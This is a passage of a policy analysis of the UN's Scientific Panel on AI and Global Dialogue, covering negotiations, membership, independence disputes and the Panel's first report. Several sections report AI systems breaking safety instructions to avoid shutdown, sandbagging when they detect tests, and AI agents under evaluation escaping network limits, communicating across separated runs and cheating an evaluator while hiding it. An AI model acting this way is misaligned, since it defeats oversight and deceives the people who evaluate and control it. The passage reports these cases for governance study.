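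The drafts do not show which delegations asked for each step. The Group of 77 insisted in March that both bodies keep to sustainable development, which is consistent with a military exclusion, but it did not ask for one in its statements. The exclusion probably made it easier for states with large armed forces to let the resolution pass.

Global Partners Digital objected that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The limit depends on a system's purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can find software flaws for a hospital that wants to repair them and for an army that wants to exploit them. The Panel can clearly study the first use, but it is debatable whether it can discuss the second, and the resolution names nobody to decide.

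### Two days a year

The resolution defines the Global Dialogue as a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and share experience, with the aim of using AI for development and closing digital divides. It lists seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
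- ways to make different countries' approaches to governance compatible;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

In the second revision, the item on capacity had read only "capacity gaps". After the Group of 77 refused to support that draft, the co-facilitators expanded the item, added the one on open-source AI and inserted a separate paragraph about help from UN agencies. These changes look like concessions to developing countries, which had lost the argument over the plenary.

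The Dialogue meets once a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Each meeting includes a plenary open to all participants, a segment for senior government members, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The General Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

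The second revision introduced a two-day limit. Two days allow about twelve hours of normal meeting time, and if all 193 UN members spoke for three minutes each, their speeches would take more than nine and a half of those hours. That would leave too little time to negotiate a detailed text. The UN tax committee, by comparison, meets for several weeks a year.

The Group of 77 had wanted more from the Dialogue. In March it proposed a separate track for governments that would lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. The International Chamber of Commerce preferred non-binding outcomes, so that participants would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording". Global Partners Digital also opposed outcomes negotiated only by states, because it feared that they would shut out everyone else. The adopted format is much closer to what the Chamber and Global Partners Digital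 wanted. A plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and states reduced it to consultations in 2027.

### What consensus cost

No state called for a vote on the AI resolution on 26 August. At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

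The Group of 77 was less satisfied than the European Union. In its statement that day, the group joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its "considerable flexibility" for a willingness to give up its core priorities. The priorities it listed included a "clear outcome for the dialogue" and a strong intergovernmental framework, neither of which it had obtained.

This supports the criticism that states reached universal agreement by accepting a weak mandate. The criticism fits the Dialogue well, since states removed nearly everything that could have made it a place for negotiation. It fits the Panel less well, because removing the plenary reduced governments' control over the Panel but gave the experts more freedom. A more closely supervised Panel might have produced a blander report. The Global Digital Compact had also limited the mandates from the start by calling for assessments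 and discussion, not treaty talks.

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, reject the charge altogether. They praise the resolution for its detail and for creating institutions with "explicit mandates, timelines, and outputs". Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity. They are right about the size of the Panel, the yearly report and the dates of the meetings, but the resolution is much vaguer about how the experts should work and what governments should do with the results.

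The Group of 77 makes up more than two thirds of the UN's membership, so if it had stayed united, it could have passed its own version, including the plenary, in a vote. Defenders of the compromise can also argue that a contested text might have produced nothing, but taken literally, this is doubtful. The Assembly has since acted on the Panel without consensus, appointing the 40 experts in February 2026 after the United States forced a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

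The greater danger was that important countries would stay away. That had happened in the UN tax talks in February 2025, when the United States walked out and developing countries then won the vote on procedure. A similar victory on AI would have given governments a formally stronger institution. But richer states had fought hardest against government control of the Panel, and some of them might have refused to nominate experts, pay for the work or take its findings seriously.

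## Who sits on the Scientific Panel, and how independent it is

Governments left the Scientific Panel's experts to write their own rules, so it matters more than usual who these experts are, who pays for their work and what outside interests they have.

### From an open call to 40 members

The Secretary-General's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 was appointed. Under Resolution 79/325, only employees of the UN system are completely ineligible.

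Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which answers to the Secretary-General. Guterres called this an "independent review" in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It was independent of governments and companies but not of the UN, and the same three bodies now supply staff to the Panel's secretariat. The reviewers had to consider expertise, range of disciplines, gender, region, countries' levels of development and governments' nominations. The FAQ doesn't show how they weighed these factors, or how many of those appointed were government nominees.

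Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly appointed all of them eight days later, in the recorded vote that the United States requested. Delegates voted on the list as a whole, so a state could not vote against just one person.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine's delegate told the Assembly that Russia's nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and warned of a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the full list, and the nominee, Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, was appointed with the other 39 members.

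The members first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### Regions, fields and employers

The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two nationals each, the most the resolution allows. The table below sorts the nationalities listed in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* by UN regional group. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are in the Western group, where they are counted for UN elections.

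| Regional group | Panel members | Share of seats | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |

The first full draft proposed eight seats for every region. Africa got eight, and the Western group got nearly twice as many. Even so, 22 of the 40 members come from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean, although these include nationals of Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Few other bodies that deal with advanced AI draw most of their members from these regions.

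Members' nationality does not always match where they work. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, but only two are American nationals. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the limit for any one affiliation, and no company has more than one.

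At least 26 members work mainly at universities and seven at companies. Five others work at a news site, Australia's national research agency, a health charity, Singapore's national AI programme and a Chinese research laboratory. The official biographies of the remaining two name no employer.

About 30 of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists or AI researchers, in fields from machine learning theory to language technology and data visualisation. The rest include a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online, two physicists, a physician and a former chief economist of a sovereign wealth fund. Most of the technical members do not specialise in the largest AI models.

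### How much the members know about frontier AI

Four members have their main job at a large American technology company, as Oweke also counts:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, where he works on the governance of frontier AI and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
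- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software.

Google, Meta and Microsoft train large general-purpose models, while Salesforce mainly applies them. Three members therefore work at companies that train models at or near the frontier, and only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI. Someone who runs a development lab in Kenya may know a lot about how Microsoft's tools perform in a clinic but very little about how colleagues in the United States train the models.

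A fourth member, Jian Wang, has a past connection as the founder of Alibaba Cloud, part of the group that develops the Qwen models. He has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since July 2023, so any direct experience at Alibaba probably predates today's systems. Some members have links to smaller models. Leslie Teo leads work on SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and Neznamov works on AI governance at the bank that develops the Russian model GigaChat.

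No member works for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. The Advisory Body, by contrast, had included OpenAI's chief technology officer.

The charge that the Panel has little frontier expertise is therefore right if expertise means having trained or tested the newest models inside a leading company, but much less convincing if it means understanding the science. Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and Bernhard Schölkopf is a leading researcher on machine learning and causation. However, even excellent outside scientists cannot see a company's unpublished training methods, its internal safety tests or the safeguards it tried and abandoned. This knowledge may be the most useful for a treaty on frontier models, because negotiators would need to know which tests work and what an inspector could check.

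The Panel's defenders can reply that states wanted breadth. In UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, Mennatallah El-Assady, a member who works on data visualisation, said the experts were "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field". Forty people who build AI models would be poorly placed to judge how chatbots affect children or whether an AI tool helps a rural clinic. Guterres also stressed this range in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, naming public health, cybersecurity and childhood development among the fields on his list.

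The resolution also lets the Panel consult outside experts informally. This addresses the complaint about who has a seat, but it does less to give the Panel access to what companies know, since an OpenAI engineer can tell it only what OpenAI permits. The Panel had also done little of this consultation by July 2026, when it described its first report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts".

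In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It covers AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel drew the immediate lesson that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The Panel had no member at OpenAI, which probably made that criticism easier to write, but also meant that none of its 40 members could explain from the inside how the company had set up the evaluation.

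### The climate and biodiversity panels compared

Oweke's comparison shows how far states departed from the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), when they designed the AI panel:

| | IPCC | IPBES | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | A plenary of governments | A plenary of governments | The experts' own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
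| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | The 40 experts |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |

The two older bodies also have separate layers for governments, an elected leadership and the scientists who write the reports. The Scientific Panel has only one layer, and Oweke points out that its members meet mostly online and that few of them know how the UN works.

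The Panel has had to compress outside review, which can run to several rounds when reporting cycles are long. Its members published their first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after they first met. By then they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They called the report preliminary and promised to update it during the year. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

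Oweke notes that thematic briefs get even less scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it during the Assembly's opening weeks. The brief came out in the same season as the incident, faster than the IPCC could have managed, but a serious mistake in it would have been harder to catch.

Who approves the text matters most when governments negotiate a treaty. Climate negotiators receive IPCC summaries that their own governments have already approved. Delegates at AI talks would receive findings that no government had accepted, and any delegate could dispute the science during negotiations.

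### Money and staff

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to donate. When Guterres presented his list in February, a South African journalist said the UN had no such resources and expected to run out of money in July. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", because the whole world had an interest in the work.

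In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose money comes from the founder of eBay. The secretariat adds that the Panel could not have done its work without their support, so existing resources were evidently not enough. No AI company is on the list, although the resolution would allow one to donate.

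The resolution requires donations to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The Panel has published the donors' names, but its July acknowledgement gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether Germany paid for most of the work or for a single meeting. The acknowledgement also does not separate cash from help in kind, or mention any conditions.

Amandeep Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, coordinates the secretariat. The July report names 21 people in it:

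- nine from the digital office, including Gill, who handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications;
- three from the United Nations University, who help to edit and draft;
- nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, among them three from UNESCO and two from the ITU.

According to Oweke, when governments wrote the inter-agency working group into the resolution, they did not want to give the secretariat to the digital office, and they expected UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. In practice, the digital office runs the secretariat with people contributed by other agencies, and the Panel's FAQ also lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among the secretariat's tasks.

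As a safeguard, the three drafters from the United Nations University report to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The Panel does not describe a similar arrangement for the rapporteurs, whose home agencies have their own AI programmes to promote. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no part of the UN reviews or approves the findings.

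### The dispute over independence

A week after the first report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the Panel so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the public has to take the Panel's independence on trust. They do not allege that anyone has captured the Panel or doubt its members' integrity.

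They found it unclear whether governments would filter the Panel's reports, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. This part of the criticism is weak, since the resolution contains no approval step and the members state in the July report that they had full discretion over its content. Governments do control the timing, since each annual report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue.

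Some members also have close ties to their own governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. All 40 members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member who keeps that promise may still hesitate to embarrass a government they advise.

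The criticism is stronger on private interests. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report. The resolution also has no rule for what should happen after a disclosure, so it does not settle whether Barral, for example, should step aside when the Panel discusses Google.

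Other scientific bodies have gone further, in different ways. Tucker and colleagues describe a range of practice:

- The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The EU (2025) set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI law, saying that the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under that standard, Barral, Nickel, Tadesse and Savarese could hardly serve on the UN's Panel, which would lose most of its limited inside experience of frontier companies. Publishing declarations of interest and requiring members to stand aside on matters that affect their employers would sacrifice much less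 expertise.

Tucker and colleagues also question how the experts reach their conclusions. The Panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its members present the July report as a "broad consensus" that no one is expected to endorse in full, so readers can't tell whether 39 members agreed with a given sentence or only 25. The Advisory Body took a similar approach, but it was giving political advice, where leaving the size of the majority unclear does less harm than in a scientific assessment.

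The researchers suspect that the choice of topics reflects who sits on the Panel. They think the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio, for example, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI that the British government commissioned. The suspicion is hard to test, because a panel that had weighed every topic fairly might have set the same priorities. Readers could judge better if the Panel published its reasons for choosing these topics.

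Their complaint about evidence is only partly fair. They note that the Panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet uses "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Their examples include estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing. The best-known estimates of this kind, which the Panel cites, come from METR, an evaluation organisation that is not a developer. But the wider problem remains, because developers hold the only data on many questions about frontier models.

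Tucker and colleagues disclose in their article that Virginia Dignum, one of the five researchers, sat on the Advisory Body, and that Tech Policy Press, the website that published it, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection refutes their argument, but readers can take both into account. The researchers want the Panel's members to disclose their connections too.

The dispute intensified in September, four days after the Panel released its brief on OpenAI, when the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's findings.

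This charge is about funders, so counting the members' employers cannot answer it. A panel with nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic could still depend on people who have money in those companies. But a shared funder does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel had just severely criticised OpenAI's incident. The acknowledgement does support the case for publishing funding amounts, conditions and individual interests, because confirming conflicts only after a newspaper has reported them damages an institution.

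At the appointment meeting in February, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. Bengio has worked under such rules before, on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose UK government page includes the project's principles and procedures. The Scientific Panel does not appear to have published an equivalent.

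Tucker and colleagues say the Panel could adopt three of their five proposals on its own: a published method for reaching conclusions, records of how the experts deliberated, and reports that show where they disagree. The other two need action by member states and the UN Secretariat. One is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw and full disclosure of funding. The other would replace national donations with pooled money and separate the scientific work from the digital office. Governments can take up both when they review the Global Digital Compact.

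## What the Panel's first report gives to negotiators

The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Panel's members first met in March. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that they wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The 58-page report uses figures up to May and covers seven fields, from health and farming to security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027.

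Ressa called the report's contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that all the members agreed on. The disclaimer at the front of the report refers only to a "broad consensus", so a delegate who quotes the Panel in a negotiation would be safer relying on that. Ressa's remark still helps explain the report's tone, because 40 people who have to agree will tend to drop the most alarming claims, and probably the most reassuring ones too.

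### Control, testing, computing power and existing rules

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The gap is widest for AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and it reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also found that nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure, and that adding a human reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve the results. This matters to negotiators because human oversight is one of the Global Dialogue's seven topics and an easy phrase to agree on.

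Some of these findings rest on old sources. The Panel cites only *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, for its statement that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. It cites a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues as evidence of models lying and cheating to avoid shutdown. The conclusions may well be right, but a sceptical government could challenge the sources.

The Panel described several problems with testing that make each other worse. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, and some may have memorised the answers during training. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and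 aircraft, which independent assessors check.

Better access would help, but access alone doesn't produce evidence that governments can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A treaty inspector working on the same terms could report conclusions to other states, but could not share much of the evidence behind them.

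The Panel's figures on computing power are among its most useful for negotiators. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. At each of three steps in the chip supply chain, one company holds at least 80% of the world market: ASML in the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in making the chips and NVIDIA in designing them.

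The Panel treats this concentration mainly as a danger to democracy and to countries that depend on foreign systems. Though the Panel does not draw this conclusion, the concentration also means that an agreement to limit or track AI hardware would need the cooperation of only a few governments. That would make the agreement easier to monitor, but it would also give each of those governments something close to a veto.

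The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. It found them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely tested for their effect in practice. Negotiators often start by copying a rule that works somewhere, but the Panel can't yet tell them which rules work.

### The evidence dilemma

A problem that the Panel calls the evidence dilemma underlies all these findings. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel took the idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the other large assessment that Yoshua Bengio leads.

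Bengio illustrated the problem at the launch with research on jobs. A careful study of AI and employment takes a year or two, so it describes the effects of systems that companies have since replaced. Early signs of job losses among young workers might be noise or the start of something much larger. A government that waits for the next study will get a better answer, but that answer will also be about older systems.

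Acting early is also risky. Governments could ban something harmless, or write into law a test that developers soon learn to pass. The Panel argued that the risk of delay should be taken seriously because some mistakes with AI are irreversible, but it judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Bengio advised decision-makers to look for policies that work whether AI soon plateaus or keeps improving exponentially.

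The dilemma is harder for treaty negotiators than for a national regulator, who can amend a rule within months. The UN tax talks, for example, are due to take five years to reach a final text. To get around this, negotiators could put lasting duties in the treaty, such as testing models and reporting incidents, and leave the technical limits to an annex that states can revise more easily, though states would then need to trust whoever proposes the revisions.

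### How fast the figures age

The Panel's evidence on AI agents shows how quickly a number can go out of date. The number comes from a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

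The Panel's summary cited a doubling time of four to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The growth factor over a given period is 2 raised to the power of the number of months divided by the doubling time. The Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue of May 2027, ten months after the first Dialogue.

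| Doubling time | Growth over ten months | A 10-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (slow end of the Panel's range) | 2.7-fold | 27 hours |
| 4 months (fast end of the Panel's range) | 5.7-fold | 57 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 6.9-fold | 69 hours |

METR's new figure lies just outside the Panel's range, so the Panel was not far wrong. The width of the range is a bigger problem, because its two ends differ by a factor of two after only ten months. The data are also older than the report. They stop in May 2026, so by the next Dialogue they will be a year old, and horizons will have grown 3.3-fold at the slow rate or tenfold at METR's. Over a three-year negotiation, the two rates would give growth of about 35-fold and 1,000-fold. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows why a treaty that defined dangerous AI by the length of task it can complete could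 be out of date by the time it is signed.

The measure has limits. A model that fails half the time is not ready to work alone, and software may be a special case. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. The focus on software is less of a problem for judging cyberattacks, which depend on software skill.

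### What thematic briefs can add

Resolution 79/325 allows the Panel to publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports, and the United Nations describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". A brief of a few pages every three months, with updated doubling times and test scores and the date of each figure, would solve much of the problem of figures going out of date. Bengio's other project, the *International AI Safety Report*, did something similar in October 2025, when it published a "Key Update" between its first two editions.

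By the end of September 2026, the Panel had released one brief, which responded to the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The Panel's July list of possible subjects included child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but no regular update on capabilities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what the agents did between May and July. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The paper relies on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR. It gives no probability or date for a more serious loss of control.

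The brief's most useful finding for negotiators may be that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. That is a practical reason to share incident reports across borders, which states could agree to do without first settling how dangerous AI is.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the goals of AI models, and neglected the familiar remedy of holding companies liable. Their criticism is fair about emphasis, since the Panel called the agents' goals the more serious concern. But the Panel also named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. The two explanations are compatible,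 because a company can be liable for a poorly secured test and still not know how to train an agent that won't try to escape from it.

### Compared with the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* covers only the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them. Its first edition came out in January 2025, more than a year after governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. It drew on 100 experts put forward by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The Panel had 40 experts and four months to cover a much wider remit.

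The difference in depth is clearest on frontier AI. The Panel's chapter on security and the environment is about two and a half pages long, and more than half of it is a case study of models that find software flaws. The Panel's report cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma, the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and the judgement that current governance is insufficient. On these points the Panel is summarising the Safety Report, which is itself a summary. A delegate who needs the underlying argument, or the objections to it, should read the Safety Report.

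A government also can't treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads both and one relies on the other.

The Panel's advantages are its breadth and its standing with all UN member states. For example, it reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also compares American data, in which employment has fallen for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect. Negotiators will need such evidence if an AI agreement is to cover more than frontier models, and the many countries that don't build frontier models are unlikely to sign an agreement that covers only those.

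### What a drafter could use

A treaty on AI would need to define what it covers, decide when its duties begin, sort the risks and provide a way to check compliance. The Panel's work so far helps with some of this:

| Part of a treaty | What the Panel offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Descriptions of AI systems, agents, deception and loss of control | A precise test for which models count as frontier AI |
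| Thresholds | The finding that leading developers hold back models above risk limits they set themselves | A common limit, whether in computing power, test results or expected harm |
| Risk categories | Misuse, attacks on AI systems, alignment failures and harm to societies | A scale of severity or likelihood |
| Verification | A list of what makes tests unreliable and what access outsiders need | A way to check that states keep their promises |

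The Panel's definition of loss of control is the closest to treaty language. In the September brief, the Panel applies the term to cases where people have no reliable way to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system. A drafter would still have to settle what "reliable" means, and whether one failed attempt to stop a system counts as loss of control.

The lack of thresholds is a more serious gap. The Advisory Body had listed uncontrollable AI as one possible trigger for creating a new agency, but did not say how to measure it. The Panel has now gathered evidence on uncontrollable AI, but has not suggested a measure or judged whether AI has reached that point.

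The Panel uses "verification" to mean checking that an AI system works as intended. This could cause confusion, because in arms control the word means checking that a state obeys a treaty. The Panel does not discuss how one country could confirm what another is training in its data centres, which is probably the hardest technical question for any binding limit on frontier AI.

A simple comparison of open and closed models may be more useful. When a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private, it can restrict access or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse and cannot recall the copies. A duty to test an open model therefore has to apply before release. The Panel also stresses that open models let poorer countries adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, so a treaty that discouraged them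 would meet resistance.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms, but says scientists poorly understand how much this adds to the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The Panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot cover part of the subject.

The definition of AI is in dispute. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions and decisions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording leaves out the people who develop and train the models. He traces how successive official definitions have moved the designers further from the system since 2019, when the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives". He fears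 that policies based on the UN's version will repeat the omission.

Salvaggio concedes that the Panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with its definition. Bengio had partly answered this objection at the launch by saying that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". A treaty's definition settles which systems it covers, while separate articles set out who must do what, so a definition that doesn't mention developers need not exempt them from duties. But a delegation that wanted weak duties could still use the Panel's wording to present harm as something machines do by themselves. A drafter could prevent this by defining "developer" and "deployer" next to "AI system".

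### Talks with the developers

Because companies hold so much of the evidence, the Panel considers structured talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical". It says such talks already happen in venues such as the AI summits, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China, standards bodies and the companies' own Frontier Model Forum. But it finds each venue partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks open to every country, alongside the existing venues.

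This endorsement is modest and concerns dialogue, not treaty negotiations. The Panel cites no evidence for it. The Panel also assumes, following the Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact, that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale. A UN panel with a UN secretariat was unlikely to assume otherwise, so governments that prefer a smaller group will not find this persuasive. The case for universal access is sound, but the Panel does not explain why OpenAI or DeepSeek would share more in a forum of 193 governments than they do now.

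### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He argued that scientists can establish facts, but that what people want is a matter of values, and mixing the two distorts the facts. Ressa added that the restriction on recommendations makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

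The co-chairs had little choice about leaving out recommendations, since states had required the reports to be "non-prescriptive". But they also defended the rule, with some justification. If the Panel had recommended a testing agency, any government opposed to the agency would have had a reason to reject the findings on testing as well. Bengio said that people who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised keeping findings separate from recommendations.

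A reporter from Agence France-Presse used the same comparison against them, saying that the climate panel had also spent years describing the science and it had not worked. Oweke calls the underlying tension a "fragile equilibrium", in which governments need advice that fits political realities and scientists need freedom from politics. He warns that a body that loses either kind of trust loses its authority.

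Bengio answered that the UN had given the political half of the work to the Global Dialogue, and Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". This is the weakest part of their defence, because the Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary and so cannot prescribe anything either. If the Panel may not propose rules and the Dialogue may not negotiate them, nobody in the UN system has the job of turning the findings into a draft.

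The separation is also less clear than the co-chairs suggested. In the July report, the Panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the most urgent governance change is to regulate how persuasive systems work instead of policing individual posts. UN News covered the September brief under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Governments that dislike such advice will notice it anyway, and those that want to act still have no detailed proposal.

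The Panel could do more without breaking its mandate. For example, it could compare two ways of carrying out a duty to test frontier models, national testing and an international inspectorate, and set out what each would cost, what access it would need and which dangers it would probably miss. The September brief does a little of this by reviewing practice in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options. The Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states, so governments could ask for that comparison before they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

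## The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Scientific Panel presented its report to governments on 6 July 2026, the first morning of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Governments had two days to discuss AI but no mandate to negotiate, so the meeting is most useful as evidence of what kind of agreement different states might want.

### Preparation and format

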